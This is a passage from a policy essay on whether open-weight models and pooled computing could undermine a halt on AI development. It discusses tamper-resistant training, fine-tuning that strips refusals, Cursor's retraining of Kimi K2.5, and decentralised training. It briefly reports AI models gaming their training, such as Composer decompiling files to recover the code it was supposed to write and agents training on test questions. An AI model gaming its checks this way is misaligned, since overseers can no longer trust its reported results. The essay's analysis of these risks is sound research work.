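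This is a real improvement, but fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes little computing. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of this size would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or three and a half hours on one H100 at full speed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily use more computing time, and suggest that good data would be harder to get. Their filtered models could also use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text.

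Filtering is also expensive for a developer that wants to sell a full model to vaccine researchers and publish a restricted one, because it has to train both. Modular training avoids the second training run by storing knowledge of sensitive subjects in separate parts of one model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each sensitive subject its own small module. When the training software reaches a text on virology, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can then delete the module before publishing the rest of the model.

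Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio and others at Anthropic, tested models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on the subject, and one training run replaced five. The method also worked better than filtering when half of the training texts had no subject label, as is likely in practice, but the removal was still partial. On the deleted subjects, the model predicted text as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering.

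They tried to restore the deleted subjects with only about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability. Their largest model was also tiny by current standards; Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights. Encouragingly, the larger models they tested were worse at the deleted subjects and harder to retrain in them.

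Roland and colleagues did not know whether the separation would survive post-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers some evidence that it can. The paper uses a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or experts. The router learns to send hazardous material to particular experts and keeps doing so during fine-tuning, so new hazardous knowledge collects there too. The developer removes those experts before publishing the model and keeps the complete version for authorised users.

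Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users. The complete model could then leak, as LLaMA did.

Few developers seem to test how well their models resist tampering. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no results on it. Researchers have also used such different attacks and measures that it is hard to tell which defences work best. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests to address this, and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models.

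Nearly all of this work aims to prevent misuse. To support a halt, a developer would have to remove the model's skill at AI research. That skill overlaps heavily with programming and mathematics, which are much of what people want these models for. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps that much with useful ones, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

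## How much more capable can a released model be made?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a release gives other people a permanent starting point for further work. Advocates of a halt think those people can make the model much more capable (premise 2). A common reply is that gains after release are modest. The best evidence for the premise comes from Cursor, an American company whose software helps programmers write code. In 2026 it turned a Chinese open-weight model into a close rival of the best closed models at programming. OpenAI provided the best evidence for the reply in 2025, when it tried to make its own open-weight model as dangerous as it could and gained little. The two companies trained for different subjects and probably with very different budgets, which explains much of the difference in results.

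### Drawing out ability and adding it

Improving a downloaded model's scaffolding is the cheapest way to make it more capable. Scaffolding can let the model open a file instead of guessing what it contains, so it makes fewer mistakes. It can also let the model run a program it has written and read the error message, which is often enough for it to fix the program.

The other methods change the weights. Fine-tuning on examples can quickly change a model's style, format or willingness to answer. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in a large body of text from one field, so that it learns facts and patterns it had rarely seen. Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to score the model's attempts, but no worked answers. It works best when a program can check the result, as automatic tests do for code.

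Some of these gains draw out an ability that the model already has, and others add a new one. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

If a released model sometimes solves a problem, it already has the ability, and further training only makes it reliable. If it never succeeds, more attempts won't help, and training has to add the ability. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing a model's average score with its best-of-K score, the share of problems it solves at least once in K attempts. When training raises the average but not the best-of-K score, it has probably only made existing abilities more reliable.

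The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one is a matter of degree. If a model succeeds at a task once in a million attempts, training that raises its success rate to one in two has in practice added the ability. Still, the distinction matters for a halt. If outsiders can only draw out abilities, the released weights limit what they can achieve, and a developer could in principle look for that limit before publishing. If outsiders can add abilities, the limit depends on their own data and chips.

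### An estimate from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results on techniques applied to a model after its first large training run. They converted each improvement into training computation because different tests use different scales. If a technique lets a model trained with computation *C* do as well as an ordinary model trained with a larger amount, *C*′, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C*′/*C*.

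One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on several tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the fine-tuning improved the model more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the model's original training.

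Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, although a few techniques made the model a hundred or more times as expensive to run. They concluded that far more people could improve frontier models than could train one, and suggested that developers leave a safety margin for improvements nobody had yet found. This is close to the halt advocates' second premise.

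Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single one of these estimates. Most of the gains were also narrow. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas 20 times as much training would improve nearly everything it does. The researchers did not know how far the gains would add up when someone combined several techniques.

Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use were extras in 2023, but gpt-oss and Kimi K2.5 were trained to do both before release. The weights someone downloads in 2026 therefore already include many of the inexpensive gains. The 2023 figures mostly measure the difference between a raw model and a finished one, so they probably overstate how much outsiders can still improve a released model.

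### What Cursor made from Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI published Kimi K2.5, an open model, early in 2026. It has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In March, Cursor launched a leading product, a programming model called Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's weights. After outsiders noticed, Cursor admitted that it should have said so. Aman Sanger of Cursor said that K2.5 had done best of the many base models the company compared. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the two companies had an authorised commercial arrangement.

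The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor began with continued pretraining, mostly on code. Most of this used passages of about 32,000 tokens. Cursor then trained more briefly on passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could follow large projects, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. Cursor gave the model realistic programming jobs, with the same tools it would have when customers used it, and scored the results. Cursor also rewarded clear code and quick answers to easy requests. On long jobs, the model had to summarize its progress and continue from the summaries, and Cursor applied the finished job's score to the summaries too.

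To check that the first stage was worth doing, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on an open Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after the reinforcement learning.

Several research groups have found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Cursor found that both the average score and the best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts, rose during training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush interprets this as a sign that the model was "learning new solution paths". The result is good evidence that Cursor added some ability, but the training could also have made common some successes that were previously too rare to appear in K attempts.

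Composer 2.5 followed in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company started from the same K2.5 weights and used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one kind of task, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it so that the program's original tests passed again. Cursor also inserted short hints at the points where the model had gone wrong in a long job, and trained it to behave as if it had seen them. The harder training also led Composer to find ways to cheat, such as decompiling leftover files to recover the code it was supposed to write. Cursor caught this with monitoring software, but a less careful team might have missed it.

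The table compares the models on four tests. CursorBench consists of real tasks from Cursor's engineers, and version 3.1 is harder than version 3. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of reported bugs in open-source software. All scores are percentages, and those in brackets come from the model's developer.

| Model | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
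| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | – | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | – | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | – | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 64.8 | (80.5) | (69.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 64.3 | (77.8) | (82.7) |

On CursorBench 3, K2.5 was 28 points behind GPT-5.4, and Composer 2 was less than 3 points behind. This comparison is the most impressive, but it also favours Cursor the most, because Cursor wrote the test and trained Composer 2 on similar jobs with the same tools.

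Results on the public tests are more mixed. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 14 points above Cursor's measurement of K2.5 and 11 above the score Moonshot reported. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored almost 9 points above Cursor's measurement but less than 1 above Moonshot's figure. Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 by 6 to 8 points on both public tests. It roughly matched Opus 4.7 on all three tests in the table but scored 13 points below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench.

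Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis support this. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reported that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tasks, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each in its own developer's software and at a high effort setting. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7.

These results show that people who hold a model's weights can improve the model as well as use it, which refutes the simplest doubt about premise 2. They don't show that an outsider can take a released model past the frontier, because Composer 2.5 only came close to the best closed models of its month, and in one subject.

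### Did 85% of the computation come after the base model?

Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's computation went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the total includes Moonshot's training of the base model, Cursor used several times as much computation as Moonshot did. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reported the figure as a share of the "compute budget", which could mean Cursor's own computation alone. Cursor didn't give a total or a unit, so outsiders can only check whether the percentage is plausible.

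Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* estimates that Moonshot trained the model on roughly 32 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 32 × 10¹² ≈ 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If Moonshot's compute was 15% of the total, Cursor's was 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 times as large, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses about eight operations per weight per token, two to generate an attempt and six to learn from it. Cursor could therefore have processed about 135 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Moonshot. This is possible, but it is a lot for a specialised model.

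The claim is easier to believe if Cursor counted chip time or money. In reinforcement learning, a model generates long attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, so each FLOP takes more chip time than in pretraining. At 40% of full speed, Moonshot's training would have taken about 4.3 million hours on H100 chips. Cursor's share would then be about 24 million hours, which would cost $48 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

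Sanger had described the training of Composer 2 as "a 4x scale-up". He did not say what the baseline was, but if he meant that total computation was four times the base model's, Cursor contributed 75% of it. A rise to 85% for Composer 2.5 would fit its larger number of tasks, so the claim is plausible. It implies a budget in the tens of millions of dollars.

The final training run is also only part of the expense. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined several AI developers and found that they spent most of their research compute on other things, such as experiments. Cursor presumably had similar costs, though a later team could avoid some of them because Cursor published much of its method.

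Few people who download weights have resources like these. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *The Batch*. Cursor has since started training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. Cursor may have wanted to stop depending on Moonshot, among other reasons, but the decision suggests it expected more from a new base model than from a third round of work on K2.5.

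Moonshot's own work suggests that large gains can extend beyond code. Three months after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index, which covers many subjects. The weights that anyone could download in July could therefore be improved at least that much, though an outsider would have found this harder without Moonshot's data, training software and knowledge of how it had built K3.

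### OpenAI's search for the worst case

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips, who could not have trained such a model from scratch. The team then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

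The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could use the web browser. The training largely drew out ability that the model already had. The model still scored higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, only once, by one point. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had created training data to address that weakness.

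In cybersecurity the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, problems that are not specific to hacking. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including most of the urgent ones. Its remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published the thresholds at which it would call a model's abilities "High". Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below "High" the model ended up, though they can judge how hard OpenAI tried to make it more capable.

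The study is fairly strong evidence that an attacker with a few million dollars would have gained little from gpt-oss in these two subjects. It is weaker evidence about the case for a halt, because it did not test whether the model could help to improve AI, which is the danger many halt advocates fear most. OpenAI also tracks that danger, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought current models were far from posing it and that a little more fine-tuning would not change this.

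The attacker that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined had less money than some real companies. METR pointed out that their study did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. Cursor has since done this kind of retraining for programming, although it did not publish the weights. If the estimate of $48 million is roughly right, Cursor spent between 5 and 48 times as much as the imagined attacker. It also used continued pretraining, which Wallace and colleagues did not try but thought might have produced further gains.

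The source of the training data may matter as much as the budget. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that several older open-weight models gained far more from training on a stronger model's outputs than from training on textbooks or their own outputs. This supports premise 2, but this kind of distillation mostly brings a model closer to its teacher, so under a halt the gains would probably slow once outsiders had caught up with the strongest model they could still use.

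A modest gain is also less reassuring when the released model is already close to the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on one biology test.

That starting point has risen quickly since. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested how far models could get in a long simulated attack on a company's network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the leading American models. The test was different from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that gets this far has largely overcome the problems with time and tools that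 held gpt-oss back. In the notation of the argument, OpenAI measured a small *g* at one value of *c*, and developers have raised *c* a long way since.

Later work has described such tests more than it has repeated them on stronger models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to rigorously estimate the worst that people could do with an altered model.

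### The same weights with better software

Scaffolding and longer inference require no training run. To measure their effect, testers have to keep the weights the same and change only the software around the model or the time it spends on a task.

Cursor's figures for other companies' models come close to such an experiment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists many of these models' scores in Cursor's own scaffolding alongside the scores their developers reported. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the developers' figures were higher by 8 points for Kimi K2.5, 6 for GLM-5 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's scaffolding, while OpenAI reported 77.3. A few of those points are due to refusals, which Cursor counted as failures. GLM-5 scored 3 points higher on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's scaffolding than in Z.ai's.

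Moonshot and Cursor may have used different prompts and effort settings, so software may not explain all of these differences. The differences are still large compared with the gains from training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, K2.5 scored almost as high in Moonshot's setup as Composer 2 did in Cursor's, even though only Composer 2 had the extra training.

Letting a model work for longer gave smaller gains. On CursorBench 3.1, GPT-5.5 rose from 59.2 at its default setting to 64.3 at a higher one, and Opus 4.7 rose from 61.6 to 64.8. Running many copies in parallel can also save time. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that a group of copies finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single one.

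OpenAI's team tried to make gpt-oss more capable in similar ways, with little success. They had many copies of the model answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, which did not help. In cybersecurity, they had the model propose several next steps and choose the best, which raised its score by less than four points.

Repeated attempts can achieve more when failure does little harm and success is easy to recognise. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They noted that someone searching a copy of a program for security flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught. Much AI research resembles the search for flaws, because a researcher can try many changes to a training program and keep whichever gives the best result. The cost of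 each trial limits how many a researcher can run, and it is small for a toy model but enormous for a frontier one.

Overall, better scaffolding and longer inference seem to add between zero and about 10 points on current tests. These gains spread easily because good scaffolding is often free to download. But this estimate comes from comparing one competent setup with another. MIRI worried about new kinds of scaffolding, which could add much more, as tool use once did.

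### Who can get which gain

How much further training can improve a released model depends heavily on the subject. Programming is close to ideal, because code is plentiful and software can score millions of attempts automatically. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check the proof. Many cybersecurity tasks are also easy to score, so the small gains on gpt-oss may be due more to that model and the 264 puzzles used than to the subject. Laboratory biology is much harder to improve, because experiments are slow and expensive, and some of the important knowledge is practical skill that few people have written down.

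AI research is only partly easy to score. Programming is a large part of it, and small experiments produce a score within minutes or hours. Choosing which large experiments to run takes judgement, which is much harder to score. Cursor's success makes it likely that a rich outsider could make a released model better at programming. Neither Cursor's published scores nor OpenAI's study measured the rest of AI research, which would matter most to a halt.

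The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, leaves out the danger of people losing control of AI. They wrote it at Z.ai, which publishes open weights, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes this danger worse. This fairly describes the published experiments, but there are so few on this question that the finding is weak evidence that the danger is small.

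A few hundred dollars can change how a very large model behaves. Evaluators in an April 2026 safety study fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. For that amount, people can remove refusals or teach a narrow skill, and they can add any scaffolding others have shared. There is little reason to expect spending at this level to raise general ability much.

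With a few million dollars, OpenAI's hypothetical attacker made a model more useful as a biology assistant but barely improved it in cybersecurity. The same sum might achieve more with a model whose developer had done less post-training, since more of the cheap gains would be left. With tens of millions, a company as skilled as Cursor could bring an open-weight model close to the best closed models in a subject where software can check the answers. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise.

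For premise 4 to hold, outsiders would have to surpass the best closed models. A halt would presumably begin while governments still considered those models tolerable, so matching them would not reach the level *d* that the halt exists to prevent. Composer does not show that anyone can go beyond the frontier by working on someone else's weights. K3.1 Pro comes closer, since it overtook a leading closed model on a broad index, but it was made by the company that had built the original. Many large companies and most governments could afford $48 million for an attempt, but hobbyists could not unless they found a way to combine their computers.

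## Can outsiders pool their computers to train further?

Hobbyists can't afford to improve a released model as much as Cursor did, but they could try pooling their computers, or building on one another's results until many small gains add up. Volunteers and start-ups have tried both. The largest model they are known to have trained from scratch over the internet used about a thirteenth of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, and it performs like a model from 2023. It is easier to pool computers for further training of models that companies have already released.

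### Why developers train in one place

In the simplest kind of large training run, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. At each step, every group calculates how it would adjust the weights. The groups then exchange these adjustments, average them and apply the result, so that their copies stay identical. A full set of adjustments is about as large as the model.

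Inside a data centre this takes a fraction of a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the links within a server at hundreds of gigabytes a second and those between servers at tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of one gigabyte. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), calculated what that would mean for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. Sending and receiving one set of corrections, at 32 bits per weight, would take

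2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. Training needed some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last more than 5,000 years.

Reliability is another problem, because in an ordinary training run one failed chip stops all the others. Meta's largest Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and volunteers' computers drop out far more often than chips in a data center.

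### Sending less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each group take many steps alone and then exchange only the total change. With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic falls 500-fold and the model is only slightly worse. But the model gets worse as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight does as much damage as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation to match a run in a data centre.

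Contributors can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the corrections into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each value sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits (4,096 × 32) to 896 (64 × 14), a 146-fold reduction. The software saved the values it left out and added them to the next round's corrections. Contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange results over ordinary internet connections.

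These methods still require each contributor to have enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, instead gives each contributor a few of the model's layers. Each contributor's computer compresses its intermediate results about a hundredfold and sends them to whoever has the next layers. People with consumer graphics cards can therefore take part, and none of them ever has the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops this into a way to train and run models without the full weights ever existing in one place. A group could in principle use such a model for years without publishing it.

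### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, most of the chip time goes into generating attempts. A contributor who does only this needs a copy of the model but has no corrections to exchange, and sends back text, which takes up very little space. Contributors also don't have to update their copies at the same time, because attempts from a version of the model that is two to five updates old are still useful.

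Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announced a run of this kind that anyone could join, for a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted the weights. Generating attempts, which is easy to spread across scattered computers, therefore took about 80% of the computation.

The contributors need regular copies of the updated model. Covenant AI, the company that organised Covenant-72B, says it has cut these updates from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes with no loss of accuracy, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*. At 60 megabits a second, that shortens each transfer from half an hour to about 14 seconds.

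Fine-tuning on examples can work over the internet too. Nous Research, an American start-up, trained the same model twice, once in the usual way and once on 24 nodes spread across data centres and connected by its Psyche network. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version trained just as fast and scored higher on a set of tests. This is a single comparison by a company with an interest in the result, but it suggests that spreading out the work does little harm at this size.

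INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Hermes 4.3 from ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. Training an existing model further on pooled computers depends on released weights, unlike pooled training from scratch.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares the main runs over the internet with two conventional ones. The FLOP figures use the usual rule of thumb.

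| Model | Where the chips were | Weights (used per token) | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet, 330 contributors | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 nodes | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, about 17 contributors at a time | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
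| Marin 535B | Donated chips | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Company's own run | about 1 trillion (32 billion) | 32 trillion | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |

Marin is a public research project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the expected end date of Marin's first large training run.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the most impressive of the training runs done over the internet. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and at least 70 contributors did. Those chips are made for data centres, so the contributors were not typical hobbyists. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimated that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands.

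Covenant AI's model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. By the rule of thumb, training it took 57% as much computation as training Meta's model. Spreading the training across scattered computers cannot have hurt the model much, though Covenant AI also had the advantage of newer public data.

Larger models from these runs are not reliably better. When Lidin and colleagues tested Consilience, Nous Research's 40-billion-weight model, it scored 24.2% on the same exam, about what guessing among four answers would give.

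Pluralis-8B is much smaller, but it is the best test of what ordinary people's hardware can do. Over 40 days, computers joined the training run 669 times and left 607 times. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would have.

### Do many small improvements add up?

Contributors don't have to work at the same time. On Bittensor, the blockchain network that also hosted Covenant-72B, a project called Teutonic ran a contest from June to August 2026. Contestants downloaded the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best only if it was clearly better at predicting text the organisers had selected. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the winning model's download page, 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded.

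The best model was the 191st winner. Each winner had to reduce the prediction error by at least 0.0015, on the usual logarithmic scale. If the organisers had used the same mix of text throughout, 191 such steps would have reduced the error by at least

191 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.29,

which would raise the probability the model typically gives the correct token by about a third (e^0.29 ≈ 1.33). In fact they changed the mix as the models improved, so the total is only a rough guide.

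This project gives the most direct evidence of any community project that small gains can add up to general ability. The contest rewarded better prediction of varied text, and the model did well on tests of science, common sense and mathematics. It averaged 62.3% on eleven tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has over eight times as many weights. But nobody has reproduced the scores, and the organisers have not named the training data or reported any check for leaked test questions. They compared the model only with other decentralised models and two related ones. None of the last dozen winners produced a better model than the 191st, so the gains may have been running out.

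Shared data and methods offer less direct but more reliable evidence. Covenant-72B's design follows Llama 3, its tokenizer comes from Google's Gemma 3, and most of its training text comes from a public collection called DCLM. Its method of exchanging corrections builds on DiLoCo. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* lists six public datasets that the company is combining into a recipe for future models. In October 2026 Ai2 released software for training models with up to about a trillion weights (Wiggers 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*).

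Better training text and software can improve nearly everything a model does, while fine-tuning on one subject usually helps only with that subject. But whoever has the most chips benefits most from better text and software, so these do little by themselves to help volunteers catch up with companies.

Merging is the cheapest way to combine people's work. Someone takes several models fine-tuned from the same base and averages their changes:

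merged weights = base weights + average of the changes.

Covenant AI's software did essentially this after every 20-minute round, merging the contributors' work and restarting everyone from the result. Those contributors were all training for the same purpose, and the software rejected poor submissions. People who merge models from Hugging Face often combine ones trained for unrelated purposes, whose changes can interfere with each other. A merge might combine one model's programming skill with another's fluency in Japanese. Averaging alone seems less likely to produce an ability that none of the originals had, and none of the projects above is an example of that.

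Some contributors may soon be AI systems. Clark describes a test in which AI agents had ten hours and one H100 to improve a small open-weight model's score on a benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched models and 51.1% for versions post-trained by their developers' own staff. An agent from September 2025 scored 9.9%. These figures are from March 2026 and are probably already out of date. The agents sought only narrow gains, and some cheated by training on the test questions. Thousands of agents working on one model would need a contest much like Teutonic's, with test material they could not see in advance.

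### What holds pooled training back

Epoch AI thinks existing methods, used together, could probably support a frontier-sized training run over the internet, so bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle. But it doubts that anyone could gather enough chips for such a run this decade. In December 2025 the largest active network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

Epoch AI used earlier projects to gauge how large such a network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, several times the computation used to train Kimi K2.5's base model but far short of the frontier. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the frontier of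 late 2025. But Bitcoin's participants expect to be paid, and a training network of that size would have to pay its participants too.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. The gap, then about a thousandfold, would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in roughly five years. A halt would change this calculation, because the frontier would stand still. The gap would then shrink 20-fold a year and close in

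log(1,000) ÷ log(20) ≈ 2.3 years.

Growth of 20-fold a year should worry anyone planning a halt that lasts for decades, but the growth seems to have slowed. At that rate, the record for training on pooled computers would have risen from Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025 to about 6 × 10²⁴ by late 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that.

Disagreements can also set a project back. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 10 April 2026, a month after announcing its model, in a dispute over how the network was run, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Its replacement, Teutonic, promised a model with a trillion weights, but TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that it started with a model of 0.9 billion weights. The model it published in August had 8.6 billion. Teutonic also pays only the current winner of its contest, so contestants have a reason to keep their methods secret, and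 later contestants may inherit the weights without learning how earlier ones improved them.

Community developers still depend on a few companies for strong base models. After Consilience, Nous Research turned to ByteDance's model for Hermes. Prime Intellect joined Nvidia's coalition of open-model developers in June 2026 and has been post-training Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Even Marin relies on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Volunteers have so far added little to *g*, the improvement made after release. They have gained much more from increases in *c*, which rises each time a company publishes a stronger model.

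## Would a licensing regime notice?

Cursor and the other companies that greatly improved open-weight models broke no limit on training, because none applied to them. Premise 3 is that people could continue such work during a halt, out of its reach. MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement is specific enough to test that premise. Most of the modifications described so far would have been legal under it, and nobody would have had to report them, but the largest would almost certainly have been illegal and hard to hide.

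### What MIRI's draft forbids

The draft limits the computation in a training run and the number of chips that anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

| Limit | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Further training of an existing model is illegal |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | All training is illegal |
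| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps all four numbers. It compares sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

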